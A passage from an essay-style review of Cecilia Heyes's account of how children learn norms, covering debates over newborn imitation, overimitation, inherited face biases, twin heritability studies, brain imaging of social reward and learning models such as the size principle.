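Strickland and Jacob also think that Heyes and Frith's account is circular. They argue that a pupil can learn from a teacher only if she recognises that the teacher means to tell her something, which already requires mindreading. Heyes answers that people learn a great deal from others who don't intend to teach them. She also cites the philosopher Richard Moore, who argues that communication can begin with a basic understanding of what people want and are trying to do, and some awareness of what they have seen. A child who understands this much could learn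 some language and then use it to learn about beliefs. On this view, children start with a little mindreading in a broad sense but don't inherit a concept of belief.

In the same discussion, the cognitive scientist Dan Sperber doubts that anyone could learn such a concept from scratch. To think that Leila believes the cat is on the mat, a child has to use her own way of representing cats and mats to represent what is in Leila's mind. Sperber compares teaching this to teaching an animal that sees only in black and white to see colours. Learning to read is different, because children can already tell shapes apart. Children might be able to learn the concept through reported speech. A child can hear Leila say that the cat is on the mat and see that it isn't, which gives her an audible example of someone being wrong. No one knows whether this would be enough to give her the idea of a false belief.

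Beliefs matter most for norms when someone breaks a rule by mistake. Suppose a new pupil sits in the teacher's chair because he thinks it is his own. A classmate who can't attribute this false belief to him has less reason to excuse him. Researchers could tell such stories to children in places where many pass the false-belief test late, and also give them the test. If these children stated and applied rules as early as Western children but excused mistakes later, they would probably not have needed to understand false belief to build their explicit thinking about norms. Heyes would then have to say which simpler kind of mindreading they had built it from.

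## How children come to imitate

A child who learns to bow to her grandparents has to turn what she sees into movements of her own. Psychologists call this imitation when she copies how another person moves, rather than just the result. Many norms depend on such details, including those about how to greet people, eat or pray. Some theorists think humans inherit both an ability to imitate and a drive to do things the way their group does them, and that norm-following grew out of this drive. Heyes thinks children learn to imitate. A child could also inherit the ability and learn the drive, or the reverse, so the evidence for each should be considered separately.

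### The correspondence problem

When a father sticks out his tongue, his baby daughter sees a pink shape appear below his nose. When she sticks out her own tongue, she feels it pass between her lips but sees almost nothing. The two experiences have little in common, so it is puzzling how she could know which movement would make her look like him. This puzzle, called the correspondence problem, is less serious for hands, because a baby can watch her own fingers move.

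In 1977 Andrew Meltzoff and Keith Moore reported that infants in their first weeks copied adults' facial and hand gestures. Babies that young have had almost no chance to learn what their own faces look like, so the result would be an unusually clear case of poverty of the stimulus. Meltzoff and Moore proposed that humans are born with a system that represents seen and felt movements in the same form, which lets an infant detect when the two match. Heyes objects that the theory doesn't explain how the system converts the sight of a moving face into this common form, or the common form into the infant's own movement. The theory is therefore incomplete, but it could still be true.

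Heyes's theory, associative sequence learning, explains imitation by the same kind of learning that lets a dog connect the sound of a tin opener with food. Suppose a baby often sticks out her tongue for no particular reason. If she does it in front of a mirror, she sees her tongue come out as she feels it move, and a link forms between the sight and the movement. If her father copies her while her tongue is still out, seeing his tongue strengthens the link. Words can connect the two experiences even when they happen at different times. If she hears "Tongue out!" when she does it and when her brother does it, the phrase becomes linked to the movement and the sight.

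After enough of these experiences, seeing a tongue come out activates the baby's own tongue movement. Heyes calls this two-way link a "matching vertical association". Once the baby has a link for each of several movements, she can also copy them in a new sequence. If her father sticks out his tongue, puffs his cheeks and raises his eyebrows, she learns the order by watching, much as she might learn the order of notes in a tune. Watching also activates her own movements in that order.

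On this theory, babies link a movement to the sight of the same movement because they usually experience the two together. Other people provide much of this experience by making mirrors, playing copying games and naming actions. Heyes therefore regards imitation as culturally inherited, though genes could help indirectly. She cites signs that humans are born with an unusually strong liking for events that their own actions produce or predict. A baby with this liking should enjoy it when someone copies her sticking out her tongue, and stick it out again, which would give her more of the experience she needs.

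### Do newborns imitate?

The largest study to follow newborns over time found no imitation. *Comprehensive Longitudinal Study Challenges the Existence of Neonatal Imitation in Humans* (Oostenbroek, Suddendorf and colleagues, 2016) tested 106 infants at about 1, 3, 6 and 9 weeks of age. At each visit, an experimenter presented four facial expressions, two hand gestures, three sounds and two moving objects, including a spoon that poked out of a tube like a tongue, for a minute each. The researchers compared how often infants produced each gesture in response to the matching display with how often they produced it in response to the ten others.

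The analysis of changes over time included the 64 infants with enough data. They stuck out their tongues more often at an adult doing the same than at the spoon, the hand gestures or the sounds. But they did so about as often at adults who opened their mouths, smiled or looked sad. The infants showed no sign of imitating the other gestures either.

Whether infants appear to imitate can depend on which responses are compared. Earlier experiments had often compared infants' responses to tongue protrusion only with their responses to mouth opening. When Oostenbroek and colleagues made only that comparison, they also found apparent imitation at one and nine weeks, but it disappeared when they used a happy face instead of mouth opening. They tested nine gestures at four ages, giving 36 cases. In 14 of these, infants produced the gesture significantly more often in response to the matching display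 than to at least one other display, but in none did they produce it significantly more often than in response to every one of the ten other displays.

Meltzoff, Murray and colleagues (2018), in *Re-examination of Oostenbroek et al. (2016)*, listed 11 faults in the study's design that they thought had hidden real imitation. The session was long and kept switching between displays. The infants lay on the experimenter's lap instead of in a padded seat, and some were drowsy. Newborns can't produce an "ee" sound, and there is no evidence that they can click their tongues, so those two tests were bound to fail. Each display included at most 30 seconds of demonstration. In a review of 23 studies that Meltzoff and colleagues cite, every study that showed the gesture for at least 60 seconds found imitation, compared with 31% of those that showed it for 40 seconds or less. Only 25 of the 106 infants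 completed every test at every age.

Meltzoff and colleagues also reanalysed the data and reported significant imitation of tongue protrusion at all four ages. The original team replied in *Re-evaluating the neonatal imitation hypothesis* (Oostenbroek, Redshaw and colleagues, 2019) that the objections were post hoc. Meltzoff and colleagues answered that the guidelines were published before the study began. They then compared responses to tongue protrusion with the average response to the mouth-opening, happy and sad faces, and still found a significant difference.

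Both results can be correct, because the two teams set different standards for imitation. The average response to several non-matching faces is less noisy than the response to any one of them, so comparing against the average can reveal a small effect that a test against each face would miss. But it can also hide that one of those faces draws the gesture nearly as often as the matching face does. The team that reported imitation also chose its analysis after the results were known. *Individual differences in neonatal "imitation" fail to predict early social cognitive behaviour* (2020) calls the reanalysis "statistically liberal".

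The title of that article reports a further problem for the idea that newborn imitation underlies social understanding, since infants who seemed to imitate more did not go on to show better social skills. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because in the 2016 study, how often an infant stuck out her tongue when shown the same gesture at one age barely predicted how often she did so at another. Such an unstable measure would probably not predict anything later, whether or not newborns imitate.

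### What 26 papers add up to

In *Does neonatal imitation exist?*, Davis, Redshaw and colleagues combined 336 results from 26 papers on infants up to six weeks old. On average, infants produced a gesture 0.68 standard deviations more often after seeing it than in the comparison condition (95% interval 0.39 to 0.96). Psychologists would ordinarily call that a medium to large effect.

The average combines very different results from different laboratories. Six of the 16 research groups consistently found imitation, and the rest did not. Davis and colleagues tested 13 differences in method that earlier reviewers had suggested as explanations, including how long the adult demonstrated the gesture, how long the infant had to respond and whether the infant sat in a padded seat. None explained a significant part of the variation. The least precise studies tended to report the largest effects, a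 pattern that can arise when small studies that find little or no effect go unpublished.

These findings weaken several, but not all, of Meltzoff and colleagues' objections. More than half the papers didn't say whether infants had seen the experimenter's face before the test, so the analysis could hardly show whether that mattered. Age was not one of the 13 differences. *Positive evidence for neonatal imitation* argues that most studies that failed to find imitation tested infants after the first week of life, while most studies of younger infants found it. The infants in the 2016 study were 11 days old on average at their first test.

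Davis and several of her co-authors had also worked on the 2016 study, so neither side of this dispute is neutral. Laboratories that find imitation may be better at keeping newborns alert and comfortable, or they may record and analyse the infants' behaviour in ways that favour a positive result. An experiment run by both sides together, with the displays and analysis fixed in advance, would help decide between these explanations.

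Even if infants do stick out their tongues in response to an adult's, they might not be imitating. *Enactivism and neonatal imitation* describes a proposal that an approaching tongue looks like a nipple and triggers a sucking reflex. But Meltzoff and Moore found that some infants responded only after a delay, which a reflex wouldn't explain. Another proposal is that infants explore interesting things with their mouths, since they also stick out their tongues in response to bright lights and music. If Meltzoff's reanalysis is right that infants do this more when they see a tongue than when they see other moving faces, exploration alone wouldn't explain the difference. But an inborn system for matching movements in general ought to make infants copy more than one gesture.

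In *Imitation* (2016), Heyes concluded from the longitudinal study that the capacity to imitate is learned, not inborn. The study does not establish this, because Oostenbroek and colleagues suggest that imitation may first appear at about six to eight months, and an inherited mechanism could mature by then, as teeth do. Without reliable imitation in newborns, the instinct theory loses its best argument from poverty of the stimulus, because six-month-olds have had time to learn. To show that infants did learn, researchers have to change what people experience and see whether their imitation changes.

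### Training people to mismatch

Catmur, Walsh and Heyes did this with adults in 2007. *The functions of imitative behaviour in humans* describes how participants practised moving their index finger while watching someone else move a little finger, and the reverse. The researchers measured activity in the participants' motor system before and after training. When people watch a movement, the muscles they would use to make it usually respond most strongly. After the training, the participants' motor system responded more strongly to the mismatched movement.

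This response resembles that of mirror neurons, cells first found in monkeys that become active both when the monkey performs an action and when it watches another perform it. Some scientists had suggested that mirror neurons are the inborn solution to the correspondence problem. If mismatched practice can reverse the response, experience can at least alter it. Heyes cites a similar experiment with robots. Adults usually don't imitate a robot's movements, but after brief training in which they made similar movements while the robot moved, they imitated it as much as they imitated people.

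Reversing a response through training doesn't show how the response first arose. Babies dislike bitter tastes and many grow up to love coffee, but this doesn't mean that the original dislike was learned. Genes could likewise supply a rough match between seen and felt movements, which experience then adjusts. The training may also have added a new habit that applied in the laboratory and left the old response intact elsewhere. The experiment does rule out a matching system so fixed that experience can't change its output. It also shows that associative learning can connect seeing one movement with performing another, which critics of Heyes's theory might have doubted.

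Experiments with infants come closer to the question of origin. *Baby steps* reports an experiment that varied infants' opportunities to see a new action while performing it. How closely the seeing and doing coincided predicted the infants' sensorimotor cortex activity when they later watched the action. Because the action was new to them, the experiment shows a link forming rather than an old one changing. But it measured brain activity, not imitation, and infants old enough for such training already have months of experience. The theory's boldest prediction is that a child whose hand movements were always answered with foot movements from birth would grow up responding to hand movements with foot movements, but no one could ethically test this.

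Heyes also finds support in the limits of adults' imitation. People who had watched someone press a complicated series of keys could reproduce it with the same fingers, but not with their thumbs or with their hands crossed. She would expect this if they had learned to link the sight of particular movements with making them. However, the inborn system that Meltzoff and Moore proposed also represents particular body parts, so it might have similar limits.

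Together, the training studies make learning the better-supported explanation of how people match movements, but they provide little evidence about why children want to copy anyone.

### Copying steps that do nothing

Suppose an adult taps the lid of a transparent box with a feather, then opens the box and takes out a sweet. A child can see that the tapping does nothing. Psychologists call it overimitation if she taps the lid anyway before opening the box. Davis and colleagues note that great apes usually try to get the same result in their own way and are especially unlikely to copy steps of little use.

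Overimitation, the copying of visibly needless steps, raises the question of why children are motivated to copy. A child imitating an action with a feather can see her own hand holding it, so she has little difficulty matching the movement. Doubts about newborn imitation therefore hardly affect the case for an inherited drive to copy. Derek Lyons and colleagues made overimitation a well-known puzzle, and Mark Nielsen and Keyan Tomaselli extended the research to San children in southern Africa. Richard Berl and Barry Hewlett then found that overimitation was less common among the Aka, a foraging people of Central Africa.

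Evolutionary theorists think such copying could have been useful enough for natural selection to favour it, partly because people often can't tell which steps matter. Someone learning to make glue from bark does better to copy the whole procedure than to drop the parts she doesn't understand. *The Cultural Evolution of Human Nature* (Stanford, 2019) reviews a book by the anthropologist Robert Boyd, who argues that people adapt to their surroundings more by copying blindly than by working out solutions. Boyd also thinks humans have an evolved norm psychology.

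The second reason is group membership. Sauciuc and Persson summarise Tomasello's theory that by about 150,000 years ago, human groups had become so large that people had to cooperate with strangers from their own group. People then recognised fellow members by their shared ways of foraging and preparing food, and those who did things differently risked being left out. On this view, the child taps the lid because that is "how we do it". This standard doesn't depend on whether the tapping works, and she can apply it to other people too, as the three-year-olds who corrected a puppet seemed to do. A drive to copy one's group could therefore lead people both to follow norms and to enforce them.

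Learned reward could produce the same tapping. By age three, a child may have copied adults thousands of times while washing her hands, singing songs with actions or setting the table. If exact copies often earned approval, copying could become rewarding in itself, as sharing does on Heyes's account, and she would tap the lid even when she expected no praise. The tapping takes little effort, so a weak habit would be enough. She may also suspect the tapping matters in some way she can't see, since adults seldom explain why they add salt to boiling water or press a button before a machine starts.

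Aka children rarely overimitate, which counts against a drive that makes children everywhere copy needless steps to the same degree. The finding is compatible with a drive that operates only when a child thinks she is being shown a custom. Aka children may not have understood what they were shown that way, especially if adults seldom teach them through staged demonstrations. The learned-reward explanation predicts less overimitation wherever adults care more about whether a task gets done than about how. Overimitation among the San would show that it is not confined to Western families, but would not rule out learned reward.

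Researchers could test the learned-reward explanation by recording how adults in each society react when toddlers copy a task exactly and when they find a quicker way. If toddlers copied needless steps despite steady encouragement to skip them, that would count against the explanation. Even if it passed this test, Heyes's account would still need something inherited, because an adult's smile can reward a child for copying only if the child likes smiles.

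## What newborns, twins and brain imaging show about genetic inheritance

Heyes includes a liking for smiles in the genetic starter kit. She thinks that, compared with their ancestors, humans inherit a stronger bias to attend to faces and voices, greater sensitivity to social rewards, more tolerance of each other, and larger general capacities to learn and remember. In her view, none of these traits is specific to norms. Each one needs evidence that humans inherit it and that other primates have less of it.

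### Faces and voices

Rosa Salva, Farroni and colleagues (2011), in *The Evolution of Social Orienting*, tested 13 babies aged one to five days in an Italian maternity ward. Each baby sat on an experimenter's lap in front of a grey screen, and a flickering red light drew the baby's gaze to the centre. A colour photograph of a woman's face then appeared beside a scrambled version with the same colours and mix of coarse and fine detail. This meant that babies could not prefer the face merely because that mix suited their immature eyesight. The pictures stayed up until the baby had looked away for more than ten seconds, then swapped sides for a second trial.

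On average, the babies directed 61% of their looks at the face and spent 78% of their looking time on it. Without a preference, both figures would have been about 50%. Older babies did not show a stronger preference than younger ones, though 13 babies are too few to rule out such a trend.

All these babies had had at least a day to see faces. Rosa Salva and colleagues therefore showed one pair of the pictures to 40 chicks that had hatched in the dark and had never seen a face of any kind. Twenty-nine went to the woman's face first, and on average the chicks spent 71% of their choosing time near it. So the bias can develop without any experience of faces, at least in chicks. According to *Face detection mechanisms*, tortoises that have never seen a face show it too, and researchers have reported it in human babies within minutes of birth.

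These results make it more likely that humans inherit the bias toward faces, but less likely that it is new in humans. Heyes wrote that humans, unlike other primates, have an inborn preference for faces. But Rosa Salva and colleagues cite a study in which Japanese macaques that had never seen faces preferred both human and monkey faces to objects. Humans might still have a stronger preference. To find out, researchers would have to give the same test to newborns of several primate species.

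The newborn bias may not be specific to faces. *The Development of Attentional Biases for Faces in Infancy* reports that newborns also prefer top-heavy patterns, such as a triangle standing on its point, but that by three months babies prefer only faces. According to *Development of Attention to Faces during the First 3 Years*, most studies find no preference for still pictures of faces between one and three months, but a consistent preference after three and a half months. The later preference may therefore depend on what babies have learned about faces.

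Gerrans (2023), in *Cecelia Heyes's Cognitive Gadgets*, notes that even a slight bias towards the rough geometry of a face can be enough to direct a baby to other people, if looking at them is rewarding. Heyes describes how general learning could build on this bias. If smiles follow eye contact more often than they follow seeing someone look away, the baby learns to seek eye contact. If she often finds a toy or the dog where her mother has just looked, she learns to follow her mother's gaze. Babies start to shift their attention in the direction of someone's moving eyes at two to four months. This leaves time for such learning but doesn't show that they learn it this way.

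Heyes cites an experiment in which newborns sucked harder to hear speech than to hear synthetic sounds with a similar pitch. But babies can hear voices in the womb, so they may have learned this preference before birth. The evidence on faces is easier to interpret because babies don't see faces in the womb.

### Tolerance, learning and social reward

The main evidence that humans became more tolerant is that their skulls have become more feminine in shape over the last 200,000 years. Heyes infers from this, and from research on domesticated animals, that natural selection reduced the activity of androgens, the group of hormones that includes testosterone, and that this made people less aggressive to each other. A child whom many adults tolerate can learn from all of them, not only from her mother. But the inference from bones to hormones, and then to temperament and genes, could be wrong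 at any step. Softer food could also have changed the shape of people's faces.

As for general learning, Heyes thinks humans probably form associations faster than other apes, form more of them at once, and more readily tie them to a particular setting. Tying associations to a setting would help a child learn that she has to share bricks at nursery but not at home. Humans also have better working memory and self-control. The usual evidence that genes contribute to this is that the prefrontal cortex, which these abilities depend on, is disproportionately larger and better connected in humans than in chimpanzees. Heyes accepts that experience and culture also account for much of the human advantage, so the size of the genetic contribution is uncertain.

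Sensitivity to social reward matters most for norms, but the evidence for it is the weakest. Heyes relies on signs that human babies especially enjoy events they can predict or control. She suggests that evolution may have increased the activity of oxytocin, a chemical messenger in the brain. Most of the events a newborn can predict or control come from people, as when her crying brings her father. But a rattle that sounds when she kicks it would please her in the same way, and a smartphone might too. Gerrans describes babysitting with phones as a massive experiment in rewarding infants without people. If a phone can give babies this pleasure, then what they enjoy is broader than social approval.

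Babies could also learn to like smiles because smiles often come with food, warmth or touch, which they already like. Infant monkeys in Harry Harlow's experiments preferred soft contact to wire dummies that gave them food, so the pleasure of contact is probably older than humans. If babies learn to value approval in this way, the starter kit can be even smaller than Heyes proposes.

### Is a taste for approval an adaptation for norms?

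In a review of Heyes's book, Nichols, Moll and Mackey (2019) say that she calls these inherited attributes small and ordinary to emphasise that they are relatively unimportant. But a small change can have large effects. Suppose two girls are equally clever, but one finds approval slightly more pleasant. That girl repeats whatever pleases adults a little more often, which brings her more approval and more practice. After several years, she may keep many more of her community's rules than the other girl.

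Whether such a taste for approval counts as an adaptation for norms depends on whether we mean how it works or why it spread. It works on everything that people approve of, so the girl who enjoys approval will learn to greet her elders properly, but also to tell jokes and light fires. But the taste may have spread because people who had it broke fewer norms and escaped punishment.

The gene that lets adults digest milk shows how these questions can have different answers. Gerrans mentions that the gene and dairying sustain each other. The gene became common where people kept dairy animals, but it only helps the body break down a sugar. A taste for approval could likewise be a genetic response to norms without being a mechanism for processing them. Chudek and Henrich would then be right that norms changed human genes, and Heyes would be right that they did not produce a specialised way of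 learning or thinking about norms.

Heyes allows for this possibility, since she accepts that norm-related genetic changes may have been Small Ordinary ones. But nobody has shown that norms caused them. People who valued approval would also have learned useful skills sooner and been more welcome companions. The cause of tolerance is similarly unclear. Groups that punished bullies could have made people tamer over many generations, or people may have become tamer for other reasons and only then been able to live by shared norms.

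A more specialised taste should be visible in behaviour. Researchers could compare how hard toddlers work when they earn a smile by doing a task the group's way and when they earn one by finding a hidden toy. If toddlers with similar experience of both tasks worked harder for the first smile, the starter kit would contain something closer to a norm instinct.

The two accounts also differ on what the kit could achieve without a culture. In a profile from IAST, a research institute in Toulouse, Heyes says that a catastrophic war or epidemic could destroy the mechanisms people use to learn from each other, and that children born afterwards would not inherit them. The survivors' descendants would have to evolve them again culturally, though they would be better placed to do so than chimpanzees. On the evolved-instinct account, children born after the catastrophe would still inherit mechanisms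 for learning and enforcing norms, and would lack only the norms themselves.

### Falconer's estimate

Identical twins share all the genes that vary between people, while fraternal twins share half of them on average. Researchers measure how alike twins are with a correlation, which is 0 if twins are no more alike than strangers and 1 if they match perfectly. If growing up together makes both kinds of twins equally alike, any extra similarity between identical twins must come from the extra half of their genes. Doubling it therefore gives the effect of all the genes. This is Falconer's estimate of heritability, the proportion of the differences between people that is due to genetic differences:

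heritability = 2 × (correlation for identical twins − correlation for fraternal twins)

In *Infants' looking preferences for social versus non-social objects reflect genetic variation* (2023), Portugal, Viktorsson and colleagues showed 536 five-month-old twins displays of five items, one of which was a face. The proportion of time spent looking at the face correlated at 0.46 between identical twins and 0.21 between fraternal twins. Falconer's estimate of heritability is therefore 2 × (0.46 − 0.21) = 0.50, or 50%. A fuller statistical model gave 46% (95% interval 33% to 57%).

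The first twin study of mindreading, *Nature, Nurture, and Individual Differences in Early Understanding of Mind*, tested 119 pairs of three-year-olds. Scores correlated at 0.66 between identical twins and 0.32 between fraternal twins. Falconer's formula, which doubles the difference between the two correlations, estimates that genes explain 68% of the variation in scores, and the study's own model gave 67%. About two-thirds of this genetic influence was independent of the children's verbal ability.

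Claire Hughes and colleagues got a very different result in 2005 from 1,116 pairs of five-year-old twins. *The Biology and Evolution of the Three Psychological Tendencies to Anthropomorphize* gives their heritability estimate as 15%. By Falconer's formula, the correlation between identical twins' scores would have been only about 0.075 higher than the correlation between fraternal twins' scores. *A prospective longitudinal study of children's theory of mind* describes 2,232 twins, probably the same children, who did eight standard mindreading tasks at age five. *Individual differences in theory of mind ability in middle childhood* (2007) used a more advanced test with nine-year-olds and again found low heritability.

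| What researchers measured | Age | Sample | Estimated heritability |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the first look went to the face | 5 months | 536 twins | 19% |
| Proportion of time spent looking at the face | 5 months | 536 twins | 46% |
| Mindreading | 3 years | 119 pairs | 67% |
| Mindreading | 5 years | 1,116 pairs | 15% |
| Advanced mindreading | 9 years | Over 600 pairs | 12% |

Some of the fall after age three may be due to chance. If half of the 119 pairs were identical twins, the 95% interval for Falconer's estimate would run from roughly 15% to the maximum of 100%. The tests also measure different things at different ages. Few three-year-olds can pass a false-belief test, so differences between them may mostly reflect who develops early. By nine, nearly all children understand false beliefs, and scores on the harder tests may depend more on what they have read and talked about.

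The twin results are some evidence against family talk as the main reason some children are better at mindreading than others, at least at age three. If it were the main reason, growing up in the same family should make twins more alike whatever their genes, since both hear the talk. But the environmental influences on the three-year-olds were specific to each child. *The Biology and Evolution of the Three Psychological Tendencies to Anthropomorphize* reports that by age nine, twins' shared environment accounted for 22% of the differences between children, and experiences specific to each child for 66%. However, parents can talk differently to each twin, and the child-specific figure usually includes measurement error.

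### Why heritability does not reveal origins

Heritability is about why people differ, which may have little to do with how they came to have an ability. For example, nearly everyone's genes build two eyes, and most people with only one working eye lost the other through injury or disease. The number of working eyes therefore has low heritability, even though humans have two eyes because of their genes.

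In a similar case from the twin study of infants, the first look went to the face in 30% of trials, compared with the 20% expected by chance. The evidence from chicks suggests that such a bias can be inborn, but the heritability of the infants' bias was only 19%. Portugal and colleagues do not find this surprising, because they would expect little genetic variation in a behaviour as useful as turning towards faces. The low heritability of mindreading at five therefore shows that differences between five-year-olds owe little to genes, but it is not evidence that children learn mindreading from other people.

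A high heritability would not show that an ability evolved, either. Genes affect how well people read, although reading is too recent to have evolved genetically, and Gerrans notes that the genes involved also affect other capacities. Genes could likewise affect decisions in the games that economists use to study fairness without being specific to norms. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything. If identical twins responded more similarly to unfair offers than fraternal twins did, genes would be influencing those responses, but perhaps through temper or patience. In the trust game, a player decides how much money to give to a stranger, who may return some of it. Genes that make people cautious would affect that decision without being specific to trust or norms.

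Heritability also changes with culture. Suppose genetic differences in memory and attention add 2 units to the variance (a measure of how widely scores are spread) in how well children know their community's rules. In a village where all the children get similar instruction, differences in experience add another 2 units, and heritability is 2 / (2 + 2) = 50%. In a city where some children get much more instruction than others, differences in experience add 8 units, and heritability is 2 / (2 + 8) = 20%. Genes have the same effect in both places. If the city gave all its children the same instruction, heritability would rise, even though the children would depend on instruction as much as before.

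Twin studies can also count the effects of experience as genetic. Identical twins tend to look at faces for similar lengths of time, so they may have similar opportunities to learn from people. If they then develop similar social skills, a twin study will count the similarity as genetic, even if each twin learned the skills from others. Portugal and colleagues found only a faint sign of such an effect. Infants who looked at faces more at five months understood slightly more words at 14 months, but looking explained less than 2% of the differences in vocabulary and did not predict how many words they said at 24 months.

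### Agreement and disagreement in the brain

Brain imaging offers evidence about how people learn what others approve of. Heyes describes experiments in which adults judged faces or pieces of music and learned after each judgment whether others agreed. Agreement activated the brain's reward system, as food and money do, while disagreement activated areas that process punishments such as electric shocks. In another study, people learned either which of two options a group preferred or which of two boxes earned points, and both kinds of learning relied on the same mechanisms involving dopamine.

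Learning of this kind depends on prediction error, the difference between what someone expected and what happened. A woman who finds out that her friends hate a song changes her expectations a lot if she was almost sure they would like it, but only a little if she already suspected they would hate it. According to Heyes, studies that combine brain imaging with mathematical models have found that people use the same calculation to learn from other people and from their own rewards. Comparisons between species also suggest that social learning doesn't require a special process. Birds and primates that are good at learning from others tend to be good at learning alone, and red-footed tortoises can learn from others even though they live alone in the wild.

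The imaging studies concern tastes, such as liking a song, rather than obligations. Heyes anticipates this objection and replies that people don't separate what is common from what is right. But people could confuse the two in their judgments and still process an obligation differently from a popular opinion. Agreement might also be rewarding because it suggests that one's judgment was correct, rather than because it feels like approval. A more direct test would compare brain scans of people learning from others' reactions what a group allows with scans of people learning which buttons pay money.

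An inherited mechanism for norms could exist even if the same reward signal appeared in both cases. Sugar and praise can both activate the reward system, but the body detects sugar with specialised receptors on the tongue. A specialised mechanism might likewise detect that someone has broken a norm and pass the result to the reward system. The shared signal is therefore compatible with Sripada and Stich's model, in which specialised mechanisms detect a norm and infer what it requires before the reward signal occurs. The imaging results count against a narrower claim, that people need a special form of learning to adjust to what others approve of.

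Vogel and Lockwood found that social and non-social learning use partly distinct brain areas, but this doesn't support that claim, because both kinds of learning used the same algorithm. Heyes expects learning about norms to happen mainly in regions with easy access to information from other people, and she thinks these regions may differ between species. Imaging therefore provides evidence that some brain tissue is specialised for learning about people, but not that any is specialised for norms. None of these studies tested how people reason with explicit rules.

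Genes could have produced this specialisation by providing connections that carry information about faces and voices to particular learning circuits. Such connections would fit into the starter kit, because they would help children learn from people about any subject. Experience could also have produced it, as it did with the brain area that specialises in written words. But researchers cannot easily scan people who have no experience of approval, because babies experience other people's reactions from birth.

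## Models of norm learning without norm-specific machinery

A programmer can build a learner that has no mechanism for norms and see what it picks up, whereas nobody can raise a child who never experiences approval. If the learner comes to follow a norm, that norm can be learned from the data the programmer supplied, given the learner's starting assumptions. Children may still learn it in some other way. Heyes calls this the gap between "how possibly" and "how actually", and says researchers need data to bridge it.

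Models are still useful for the poverty–wealth scheme. If a model succeeds with no more data than a child has and no built-in knowledge that a child would lack, that is evidence against poverty of the stimulus. Failure is weaker evidence for it, because a different general-purpose learner might have succeeded.

### Learning from approval

In the simplest models of reinforcement learning, the learner keeps an estimate, V, of how good an action is and corrects it after each attempt:

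new V = old V + α × (reward − old V)

The part in brackets is the prediction error, and α sets how quickly the learner adjusts. Suppose a girl starts with a V of 0 for handing over a brick, a hug is worth 1 to her, and α is 0.2. The first hug raises V to 0.2, the second to 0.36 and the fifth to about 0.67. If keeping the brick is worth 0.3 to her, she has a reason to share after the second hug. The same formula would work for a rat that gets food for pressing a lever.

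It is harder to explain why she shares when she doesn't expect a hug. On Heyes's account, sharing has by then become rewarding in itself. Models can reproduce this by letting whatever regularly comes before a reward acquire some value of its own. But if the hugs stop, the same kind of learning lowers V from 0.67 to 0.54 after one unrewarded attempt and to about 0.28 after four, when she would rather keep the brick. A learned liking for sharing should therefore fade unless something maintains it. Occasional approval might, and so might habit, which depends less on an action's results.

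Approval could also have spread norms long before anyone had a mechanism specialised for learning norms. Boyd and Richerson's models of cultural evolution assume that learning from the consequences of one's own actions has drawbacks. Someone who learns about poisonous mushrooms by eating them may die, and a farmer whose crop fails can't easily tell whether the seed, the soil or the weather was to blame. A scolding does less harm, and it comes while the person is still doing the wrong thing, so it is easier to tell which action prompted it.

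People can learn norms from being scolded only if they can trust those who scold them. Early hunting parties may have met this condition, because everyone present could see who took too much meat, and parents gained if their children learned not to. Sterelny thinks hominins were cooperating as early as 1.8 million years ago. But this account, too, explains only how norms could have spread.

Nichols doubts that reinforcement explains much about moral rules. A rat learns to avoid the electrified corner of its cage by being shocked there, but hardly anyone learns that incest is wrong by committing it and being punished. Adults tell children the rule. May (2023), in *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*, replies that children probably need both instruction and reinforcement, because adults rarely spell out the exceptions. A child may hear that lying is wrong, then notice that nobody punishes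 white lies and that she doesn't much mind when someone tells her one.

### The size principle

Adults also seldom say how far a rule extends. Most people think "keep your promises" obliges them to keep their own promises, but not to stop other people from breaking theirs. Some nativists attribute this distinction between doing and allowing to an innate moral grammar. Nichols thinks children can work it out from the examples they hear.

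May explains the idea with dice. A friend has dice with six to ten sides. She picks one without saying which and rolls it 12 times, and every roll is below six. Any of the dice could have produced these rolls, but a six-sided die is about 460 times as likely to as a ten-sided one. According to the size principle, when one hypothesis falls inside another and both fit the evidence, the smaller one is more probable, unless there was already a strong enough reason to favour the larger.

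Now suppose a nursery has a rule about things on the floor. On the narrow version, a child must not put bricks, crayons, books or cups there, which makes 4 possible violations. On the broad version, she must also not leave these things there when either of two friends has dropped them, which adds 8 and makes 12. She sees the teacher object three times, always to a child who has put something down. If each case is a random draw from the violations the rule covers, its probability is 1/4 on the narrow rule and 1/12 on the broad one. The likelihood ratio is therefore:

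(1/4)³ / (1/12)³ = 3³ = 27

If the girl began with even odds on the narrow rule, they are now 27 to 1 in its favour, and she should be about 96% confident in it. If she began with odds of 9 to 1 against it, they are now 3 to 1 in its favour, or 75%. But if the teacher ever objects to someone leaving a friend's brick on the floor, the narrow rule must be false.

The strength of the girl's inference depends on which violations her teacher notices. A thrown brick is easier to notice than a failure to pick one up. If the teacher notices violations of the second kind only half as often, the likelihood ratio falls from 27 to 8, and even odds become an 89% probability that the narrow rule is right. If the teacher never notices them, the ratio is 1 and the girl has learned nothing about how far the rule extends. A child who ignored this difference in noticing would be too confident in the narrow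 rule. Nichols supports his account with recorded conversations, which suggest that adults often tell children only what the children themselves should or shouldn't do. The recordings show which examples children hear, but not how often adults overlook the less noticeable violations.

### Experiments on rules and their scope

Nichols, Kumar and colleagues, in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, point out that people also seem to use the size principle when they learn words. Someone who hears a new word applied to three Dalmatians should guess it means Dalmatians rather than dogs in general. In their research on rules, people needed only one example. Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, report that participants who saw a single violation, in which someone intentionally caused an outcome, inferred a rule against causing the outcome and not against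 letting it happen.

This is less evidence than the size principle seems to need. In the nursery, one example would move the girl from even odds to only 75%. One explanation is that people are born expecting rules to be about what they do. Ayars and Nichols propose instead that people learn to expect this because most rules they know are of this kind. If nine out of ten of the girl's rules are about what she does, she starts with odds of 9 to 1, and one example raises them to 27 to 1. Consistent with this, they found that the expectation shifts with the rules people have learned. An inherited expectation could also change with experience, so the result shows that people can learn the expectation but doesn't rule out an innate starting point.

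Nichols gives similar explanations of why people assume that a rule applies only to some people, or only to harm that someone intended. Another general assumption is that whatever nobody has forbidden is allowed. Children could learn this from how adults teach. A girl who hears only that she mustn't play in the living room can infer that she may play in the other rooms, since an adult who wanted to keep her out of them would probably have said so. May adds that many rules do extend to omissions. People blame each other for unpaid debts, unanswered emails and forgotten birthdays, and a full theory has to explain how children learn these rules too.

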